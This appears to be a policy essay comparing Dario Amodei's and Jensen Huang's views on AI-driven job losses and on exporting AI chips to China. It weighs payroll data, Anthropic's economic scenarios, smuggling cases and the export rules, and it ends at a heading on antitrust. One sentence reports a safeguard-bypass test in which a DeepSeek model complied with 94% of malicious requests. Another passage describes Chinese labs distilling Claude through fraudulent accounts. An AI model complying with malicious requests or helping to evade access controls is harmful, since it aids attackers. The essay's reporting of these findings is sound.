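Amodei's forecast about office work is easier to check than any warning about extinction. It has numbers and a time limit, and governments and payroll companies count jobs every month.

In an interview Axios published on May 28, 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability. Axios described a booming economy with 20% of people out of work as "one very possible scenario" in his mind. But he urged companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, so he presumably thought it fairly likely.

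The claim about unemployment goes further than the claim about entry-level jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten American jobs is an entry-level white-collar job. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 9%. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many other workers.

Amodei has since changed his wording several times. In January 2026 he wrote that AI "will disrupt 50%" of these jobs over one to five years, as Axios reported, which moved the end of the period to January 2031. "Will" is firmer than "could," but AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it.

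Amodei was more hopeful in May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026) quoted him in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause a "big disruption." In his June essay, he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss," but gave no share of jobs, unemployment rate or date. He does not appear to have withdrawn his original figures.

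### Huang's case for more jobs

Huang explained why he disagrees in a July 2025 interview, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, and added to his argument a year later. He distinguishes a job from the tasks it involves. "Don't mistake your task for the job," he tells young people, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. A radiologist's task is to read scans, and AI can do much of that, but the job is to guide patients and relieve suffering. Huang said that the number of radiologists had risen by about 20% because AI lets each of them see more patients, and that the number of paralegals had risen by around 10%.

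Huang then argues that higher productivity creates more demand. He concedes that Amodei would be right if people had "no new ideas" and needed no more work done than they do today. But he thinks people have plenty of ideas they lack the time to carry out, so they do more work when they become more productive. He points to history, where machines made farming much more productive and people did not run out of work. With AI, he expects everyone's job to change and some people to lose theirs, but more jobs overall.

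Huang also thinks fear of job losses is itself harmful, though that would not make the forecasts of job losses wrong. He told Axios in July 2026 that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger, and he told Ezra Klein that such fear discourages young people from going to college. If medical students had believed Hinton's forecast, hospitals might now have too few radiologists.

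The distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but Huang's best example, radiology, does not fit Amodei's forecast very well. Radiologists train for many years, while Amodei was talking about beginners, who often get the routine work. The job of a first-year lawyer who reviews documents all day is little more than one task. Huang accepts that some jobs are like this, since he said call-center work is "very likely to be highly automated."

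Farming is also a mixed example for Huang. Its share of American jobs has fallen by much more than half over the past century. People found other work, which supports him on unemployment, but this took generations, and Amodei is worried about a change that takes a few years.

Huang's claim that manufacturing jobs had grown by some 50% in recent years is hard to believe. American factories employ roughly 12 to 13 million people, so that growth would mean millions of new jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by AI investment. At that rate, adding six million would take almost 40 years. Huang may have meant a much narrower group of factories.

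Huang also exaggerated the claim he was disputing. In July 2026 he dismissed as "complete nonsense" the idea that AI would destroy half of all American jobs. Amodei had spoken only of half the entry-level white-collar jobs, which in the illustration above is one American job in twenty.

Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, replied to Huang's 2025 remarks by telling Axios that starting a conversation about entry-level jobs was "a matter of pragmatism." He said AI's producers have an obligation to be open about its likely effects, good and bad. Clark defended Amodei's decision to give the warning but did not defend the figure of half or the unemployment range. Amodei gave a similar reason in June 2026, writing that he wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt. He proposed wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paying job,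 and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs.

### What if AI does 40% of a job?

A simple example shows where the two men disagree. Suppose 100 people do a certain job, and AI takes over 40% of their tasks at the same quality. The work that needed 100 people now needs only 60. How many people keep their jobs then depends on how much more of the work customers want:

Workers needed = 100 × (1 − share of tasks AI does) × (1 + growth in demand)

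| Growth in demand for the work | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 25% | 75 |
| 67% | 100 |
| 100% | 120 |

Demand has to grow by two-thirds to keep employment where it was. It might grow if the service gets cheaper. Suppose wages are the whole cost of the service, AI costs almost nothing and competition passes all the savings on to customers. The price then falls by 40%. If customers keep their total spending the same, they get 67% more of the service, and all 100 workers keep their jobs. But if wages are only half the cost, the price falls by 20%. The same spending then buys 25% more, and 25 workers lose their jobs.

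Huang expects demand to grow enough to keep people employed. Economists call a strong version of this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The effect is real, but its size varies a lot between products. People may well ask for much more legal advice if it gets cheaper, but a company still needs only one set of books when bookkeeping gets cheaper.

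Amodei accepts that the effect exists but doubts that it will be fast enough. To grow by 67% over twenty years, demand would have to rise by about 2.6% a year, which is unremarkable. To grow that much in five years, it would have to rise by almost 11% a year. AI's share of the tasks may also keep rising. If it reached the 90% that Amodei mentioned in May, customers would have to want ten times as much of the work to keep all 100 people employed.

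The example leaves out the new tasks that AI creates and the jobs that displaced workers find elsewhere. Both would support Huang's position, particularly on unemployment. But Amodei's claim about entry-level office jobs could still be right even if everyone who lost one found work in a trade.

### Young workers in the payroll records

Some of the most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take over or greatly speed up, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

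Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall arose mainly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they fired more. The declines were largest in jobs where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it mostly to help them work.

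This looks like an early stage of what Amodei warned about. In 2025 Axios reported that he and others expected employers to first stop opening new positions or filling vacant ones, and later to replace existing staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, which is still much less than half. At that speed, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and it would have to grow nearly twice as fast to reach 50% by then. This projection may be too low if the pace picks up, as Amodei expects, but it may also overstate AI's effect, because AI might not have caused the whole gap.

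Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the difference shrank to about 9 points and was only marginally significant. Perhaps the market for young graduates weakened for other reasons, or perhaps AI mostly affects jobs that graduates do, but the payroll records don't show which explanation is right.

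Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give more reason for doubt. Using public data, they compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. They found a relative decline of about 16% in employers' records through 2025 and about 12% in a household survey through September 2026. But when they weighted the survey data differently, the survey decline shrank to about 2%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

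They then made the same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. Young workers in the same kinds of jobs fell behind by about 15% and 18%, respectively. Generative AI did not exist then, so something else can produce a decline of this size. Exposed industries also lost older workers in those periods but seem to have kept them this time, which may favor the AI explanation, though Meng and Chen's estimate is imprecise.

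Studies that compare firms or workplaces by their use of AI are a better test of whether AI is the cause, but their results conflict. Among those summarized by Meng and Chen, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline among early-career workers linked to AI adoption in Denmark. Baird and colleagues found that adopting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was associated with hiring more entry-level software engineers. These comparisons can still mislead, because firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

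### What do the unemployment figures show?

Unemployment in the United States was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November. Amodei's forecast period began in May 2026, so the fastest version of his forecast, 10% unemployment within a year, did not come true.

The November unemployment rate makes the job market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Rainey reported that unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. The official rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out graduates who give up and go back to school.

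But the missing million people are far too few to hide the unemployment Amodei described. The American labor force is roughly 170 million people. If all of the missing million wanted jobs and counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. To reach 10%, another ten million or so people would have to be out of work.

The national unemployment rate is good evidence that no general jobs crisis has begun, but only weak evidence about entry-level office jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and they can do badly for years without changing the national rate much.

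### Anthropic's own economists

The conclusions of Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, are much closer to Huang's than to Amodei's. In July 2026 he reviewed 18 months of the company's research and wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market." *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that McCrory compared people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude is used to automate with people in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen more among the exposed workers.

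McCrory's explanation resembles Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs. He pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and that complex work still needs people to direct AI systems and catch their mistakes. However, he found that hiring of young workers had softened in roles exposed to AI, and he thought much larger effects were possible if AI began to automate innovation.

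In September, Anthropic published *What will our economic future look like?*, which models how AI might change the American economy by 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks, much as in the example above. AI can speed up a task, take it over or leave it alone, and it can also create new tasks. The results depend on how capable AI becomes, how quickly companies adopt it and how long displaced workers need to find new occupations.

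| Scenario | What AI does | Extra GDP in 2030 | White-collar employment | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | About as much as the internet did | 1.6% | Little change | Within the historical range |
| Substantial | Could do half of all knowledge work, though most is still done without it | 8.3% | Falls about 4% | Within the historical range |
| Extreme | Nearly all knowledge work, almost all of it without people | 32.4% | Falls more than 20% | Nearly 12% |

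The employment figures and the extreme unemployment rate come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei gave in 2025, and it is near the bottom of that range. Even in that scenario, white-collar employment falls by much less than half. But that figure covers workers of all ages, so half of entry-level jobs could still disappear if employers protected experienced staff.

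The substantial scenario supports Huang's main point. In it, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but white-collar employment falls by only about 4%. This is partly because companies are slow to use the AI available to them, so employment would fall further if they adopted it faster.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and their results depend largely on the assumptions chosen. Anthropic acknowledged that the model leaves out recessions, government responses and very capable robots. Some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better seen as a thought experiment. Others questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, or thought even the modest scenario understated what is already visible. Anthropic also surveyed almost 11,000 Americans in August about what they expected AI to do. The typical answers implied unemployment of around 5% in 2030,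 and about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

Anthropic as a company is vaguer than Amodei was in 2025. Its *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) describes some displacement as a possible "intrinsic consequence of the technology" but adds that "we cannot say how much."

### What would count against each man?

The earliest test will be of McCrory's forecast. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to have made unemployment noticeably higher a year later. If workers exposed to AI have lost jobs much faster than others by July 2027, he will have been wrong, and Amodei's forecast will look much more plausible. Otherwise, Amodei's forecast will still have almost three years left.

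Amodei's original forecast runs out in May 2030. No outcome would strictly refute it, because he said "could", but it would be badly wrong if unemployment had stayed below 6% until then and entry-level white-collar employment had fallen by less than a quarter. How capable AI had become would also matter. In January 2026 he thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years. If that happens by early 2028 and offices are still hiring beginners in 2030, he will have been wrong about how such AI affects the economy. If AI doesn't advance that quickly, he will have been wrong about its progress, and his view of what such AI would do to jobs will remain untested.

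Huang's prediction of more jobs is harder to test because he gave no deadline, but it seems fair to hold him to the same date, May 2030. If white-collar employment has fallen by a fifth or more by then while offices produce more than ever, demand will not have grown fast enough to save the jobs, and his central argument will have failed. Unemployment of 10% would also count against him, unless an ordinary recession caused it. To rule that out, economists would have to check whether workers exposed to AI had done worse than everyone else.

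Evidence against Huang's view would probably appear earlier, in payroll records. So far the clear losses are among workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller relative decline of about 7 percentage points among those aged 26 to 30 in one of their two samples, but it nearly vanished when they accounted for education. The view that AI mainly changes jobs rather than removing them would be much harder to defend if, by the end of 2027, people in their thirties also showed a clear relative decline, or employers had gone from hiring fewer people to firing more.

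The evidence up to December 2026 favors Huang on total employment, though Amodei was probably right that entry-level workers would be hit first. Losing half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 looks unlikely at the current pace, but the forecast is not nonsense. Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, which Amodei now wants companies to limit. If they did, his jobs forecast would be less likely to come true, and low unemployment in 2030 would be weaker evidence that Huang had been right.

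## Why do the two men disagree about selling chips to China?

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down without letting China catch up, so he supports strict export controls on AI chips. Huang wants to sell older chips to Chinese customers wherever the US government allows it. The government cannot avoid the dispute because it decides who gets a license.

### How the controls work

American companies need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell certain advanced chips to China. The Biden administration introduced the requirement in October 2022. BIS rates a chip partly by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training AI models, scores about 15,800. The controls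 also cover the machines that make advanced chips, which makes it much harder for China to produce its own.

Companies tend to look for ways around limits like these. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei gave the example of Nvidia's H800. The 2022 rules capped a combination of computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. The H800 stayed within the cap because its connections were slower, but developers found ways to train models on such chips. The government closed that gap in 2023. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is poor at training but good at inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests).

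Computing power, or compute, matters because models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more of it. Developers also need compute to test new ideas and serve customers. A lab with a tenth of a rival's chips can still hire brilliant researchers, but they wait longer for each experiment and cannot train the largest models.

### Anthropic's case

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party close the gap in AI. This access is controllable because the United States can refuse to sell chips, whereas it can't take away China's engineers, electricity or data.

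Anthropic made the argument at length in *2028*, published in May 2026. According to an analysis of product plans cited in the paper, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls. Otherwise, it thinks Chinese models could be just a few months behind.

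Anthropic wants that lead partly because of what the Chinese government might do with the best AI. Repression has always needed human enforcers, which limits how much a regime can carry out, and AI could remove that limit. A government with the best model would also be the first to have that model's hacking abilities.

The other reason is safety. In a close race, companies face more pressure to release models quickly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

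Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months of that making its own systems safe and still be ahead. A country that extends its lead by speeding up has less time for safety, so he saw export controls, which hold the rival back instead, as a way to ease the conflict between staying ahead and being careful. He admitted that they might not work.

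Anthropic has given up some business over this. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions. But cheap Chinese models compete with Claude, so controls that hold them back would help Anthropic commercially.

### Huang's case

Huang thinks the export controls sacrifice America's position in chips without stopping China's progress in AI. At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, and their money helps pay for its next chips. Their engineers also get used to writing software for Huawei's chips, which makes these customers less likely to return to Nvidia. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese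 Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) makes a similar argument to investors.

Huang has also often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they are going to build a large share of the world's AI anyway, he would rather they built it on American chips.

Huang's position in December 2026 was more limited than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he defended selling older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it.

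Keeping China dependent on American chips gives the United States power only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply, and chips already sold would keep working after a cutoff. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the government can instantly cut off chips that a Chinese company rents from an overseas data center, whereas a lab that owns enough chips "can make model after model." If dependence is the aim, renting seems better than selling. Huang could answer that software habits last for many years and that chips become outdated, so buyers have to come back for new ones.

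The point about researchers may support Amodei's position more than Huang's. If China has plenty of talent, a shortage of chips is more likely to be what holds it back.

### How soon does AI become decisive?

Much of the disagreement is about timing. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, put Nvidia's argument about Huawei to Amodei, who said it was probably correct over 10 to 15 years. But Amodei expected the critical period for the balance of power to come in 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030, so he considered 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant."

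Someone who expects AI to transform military and economic power by 2030 can accept a stronger Huawei in 2038 in exchange for a lead now. Huang puts "God AI" on a galactic timescale and the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. If he is right, there is no decisive moment at which that lead would matter, and the loss of a huge market is permanent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also ties the case for looser controls to how near superintelligence is, and notes that badly designed controls have often backfired.

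But people can support the controls without sharing Amodei's fears about losing control of AI. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, attacking the flow of chips to China. Scott wants America to win the AI race and Warren wants to rein in AI development, but both object to strengthening a military rival.

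### Live lobsters and nuclear weapons

The feud over chips was public before June 2025, when Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Many people took this as proof that export controls had failed, but Amodei wrote that it made the controls "even more existentially important." He also told ChinaTalk that the United States should extend the ban to Nvidia's H20 chip.

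On April 30, 2025, Anthropic published a statement supporting the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Anthropic warned of sophisticated smuggling, including processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and graphics chips packed alongside live lobsters. The next day, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way.

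Both smuggling cases were real. Chinese customs officers had caught a woman with about 200 processors in a fake belly, and Hong Kong officers had found graphics cards in a shipment of lobsters. But these appear to have been ordinary computer parts, not AI chips. Nvidia was right that people don't smuggle modern AI servers under their clothes, but its reply did not address whether they were smuggling servers in other ways.

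Huang made the same argument about size in May 2025. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and pointing out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. He also said buyers monitored themselves very carefully.

Amodei made his harshest remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, weeks after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He told Bloomberg that allowing the sales was "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Two months earlier, Nvidia had promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

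The comparison to nuclear weapons is too strong, because a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while most buyers of an H200 will use it for things like chatbots and advertising. Amodei worries that the same chips could also train a system with great military power, which would make them more like enriched uranium than finished weapons. Even the uranium comparison holds only if AI becomes as powerful as he expects within the life of the chips.

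### What has Washington allowed?

American policy has swung back and forth since early 2025. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounted how the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. It then allowed sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's own measure. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts," according to Brookings.

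| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration requires licenses to sell advanced chips to China |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
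| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 license applications case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the H200 decision to Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping. Trump said the two had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line.

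Nvidia sold China few chips under this policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, put Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion in the third quarter. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China in November. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. Huang was defending a business that had become very small for Nvidia, though it could be large again if both governments allowed it.

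The November 2026 rule deals with another route, renting chips abroad. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia, because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic had cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way. In early 2025 Amodei had been less worried about rented chips because the government could cut them off, but he thought it would eventually have to stop the practice on a large scale.

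*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new limit. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to affect any serious attempt to build a frontier model.

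The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Suppliers also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American-owned operations there are exempt. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against a company suspected of diverting chips.

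Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a House-passed bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Senate proposals would let Congress review licenses for China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls of this kind.

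### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, of using Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said the company had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. On the same day, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms carrying out "industrial-scale distillation attacks," Axios reported.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A developer sends many questions to a model such as Claude and trains its own model to respond in the same way. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. Anthropic says Chinese labs set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

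The accusation is unproven, and the official was less certain about the chips than about the copying. If both parts are true, they are awkward for both men. Huang's chips would have helped a Chinese company copy a model made by one of his customers. Amodei's company had already banned Chinese-owned users, but the ban would have failed to keep Moonshot out. Copying also weakens the claim that chips are the main bottleneck, because a lab that can copy an American model needs less compute to get close to it. Anthropic replies that distillation still takes a substantial number of chips, so tighter controls would limit copying too.

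Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model, that summer. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reported that Huang visited Washington on July 28 to reassure lawmakers and officials. He still defends open models, and told the Senate in December that they help researchers examine and improve AI safety.

### How many chips get through?

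On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, Mollman and Feldman reported. He explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, whose machines pass through other parties before reaching a data center. He said of the companies that eventually rent the computing power, "obviously they're not my customers."

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned on November 12 after scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). He testified that he had not believed the executive was a spy and had never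 given her confidential information.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company in May 2025, ABC News reported. The same month, Huang said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Huang's confidence was clearly misplaced, but none of this shows that he knew of smuggling, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

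The amount of smuggling is harder to estimate. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

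This is one firm's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, it counts against both men. Nvidia had mocked the idea of large-scale smuggling. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that some smuggling was inevitable and that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, but he expected the controls to stop China from getting something like a million. He seems to have overestimated how well the controls would work.

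Nvidia now accepts some responsibility for where its chips go. On November 30 it announced that companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool that verifies where the chips are and who is using them. Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept this. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the committee on December 17, so the government's own enforcement will get similar attention.

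### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Huang's argument depends on Huawei being a serious alternative, but for now it seems to be a minor one. Huawei's 2026 production would be 4% of Nvidia's, or about two weeks' worth. China has little access to the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. More demand from Chinese customers doesn't solve either problem quickly.

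This also means that even modest American sales make a large difference in China. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales were about 2% of its data center revenue in the third quarter. If those chips provided as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's other products, they would have added roughly half as much compute as Huawei produces. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because older chips tend to provide less compute per dollar. But it is hard to argue that such sales are both too small to help China and large enough to hold Huawei back.

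The 4% figure is a projection from company plans, and Anthropic chose to cite it. Huawei is also not China's only chipmaker. Huang's argument gets stronger over a longer period, as Amodei conceded, because guaranteed customers give Chinese firms money and practice.

It is less clear that selling American chips would slow those firms down. China's government began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the export controls. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would delay self-sufficiency. The executive wanted to buy the chips and so had a reason to say this, but the remark suggests that China's government will support Huawei whatever the US does.

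The November rule may provide some evidence. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since BIS issued it, and thought Chinese labs might move training back to China. If they still train strong models there on Huawei chips, Huang's warning will be much more credible.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Developers don't progress evenly, and a model can be close on coding tests but much further behind on long, difficult tasks.

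A gap of several months is surprisingly small after more than three years of controls, especially if China has so little compute. Huang can argue that the controls lost Nvidia a market and achieved very little. Anthropic says Chinese labs kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that the gap would otherwise be much wider.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs did all three, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It is also convenient, because Anthropic can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind and need to be tighter if they keep up. Testing the explanation requires closing the loopholes. If the United States enforces the new rule and the gap is still only a few months at the end of 2027, compute will look like a weaker constraint than Anthropic believes. Distillation complicates the test, since it could keep the gap small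 even if Chinese labs were very short of chips.

### Does slowing down depend on the controls?

Amodei's plan to slow AI development has an obvious weakness if China continues at full speed. Leavy (2026) made this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, four days after the plan appeared. Amodei shares the concern and wrote in the plan that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers."

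A simple calculation shows how much the lead matters. Suppose American companies slow down while Chinese companies continue at the pace the Americans used to keep:

| American lead at the start | American pace after slowing | China catches up after | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | A quarter | 8 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | Half | 36 months | 18 months |

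In the top row, American companies take 12 months to make 6 months' worth of progress, so they gain 6 months for safety. If they slow down more, China catches up sooner, so the extra time always equals the lead they started with. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, almost exactly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure. With a lead of only several months, democracies acting alone could not gain that much time without falling behind.

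The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese labs rely heavily on distilling American models, because a slowdown by American labs would leave them less to copy and slow them down too. It may be too optimistic if AI systems soon do most AI research, because whichever side didn't hold back could then turn a slight advantage into a large one very quickly.

Only some parts of the plan depend on the controls. The agreed limits among companies in democratic countries depend on a lead over China, and therefore on the controls or something else that preserves it. Embedded evaluators are useful whether or not China has Nvidia's chips, and a large lead would be less necessary if China also agreed to slow down.

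The controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that fears permanent inferiority might speed up, steal more or refuse to talk. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over how safely China develops AI.

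A lead is only useful in negotiations if the country that has it wants to negotiate, and in September Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not negotiating.

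## Are the AI companies asking to escape existing laws?

On CBS, Huang claimed that the companies calling for caution want relief from existing laws, not new ones. He did not name a law in the quoted remarks, but he probably meant antitrust law. On CNBC's *Mad Money*, he called new antitrust laws for a slowdown "completely unnecessary."

### Why could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

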